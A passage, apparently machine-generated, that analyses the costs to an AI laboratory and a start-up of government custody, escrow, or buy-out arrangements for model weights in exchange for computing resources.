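Limiting custody to one year would reduce the developer's cost by only a quarter, because a model makes three-quarters of its money in the first year. The laboratory would accept custody in exchange for $100 million of computing only if custody ended within about 76 days. Even then, ending custody would not undo some losses, such as a trade secret that a rival had learned.

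Custody of a single version suits a developer that updates often. The table assumes that the laboratory releases a successor after 84 days and the start-up after a year, and that each then moves its customers to the new model. The government would then have exclusive control of a model that few people wanted. It could prevent this by claiming custody of every successor trained from the same weights, but that would bring back the investors' main objection.

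Even the laboratory would gain $80 million from accepting escrow, because it could keep selling the model as before. Part of the cost depends on how the release triggers are worded, since a vague trigger would leave investors unsure when the government might get a copy. A government that only wants continuity could probably get either company to accept escrow.

A buy-out lets the developer end custody at any time for a fixed price. If the price equals the value of the computing, the offer resembles an interest-free loan. The laboratory would immediately pay $100 million to avoid a $400 million loss, leaving it with no net gain from the offer. The start-up would never pay $100 million to avoid a $60 million loss, so its model would stay in custody.

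A lower price would attract the laboratory without binding it. At $50 million, the laboratory would accept the computing, buy its way out on the first day and keep the weights. The government would have spent $50 million without gaining control of the model.
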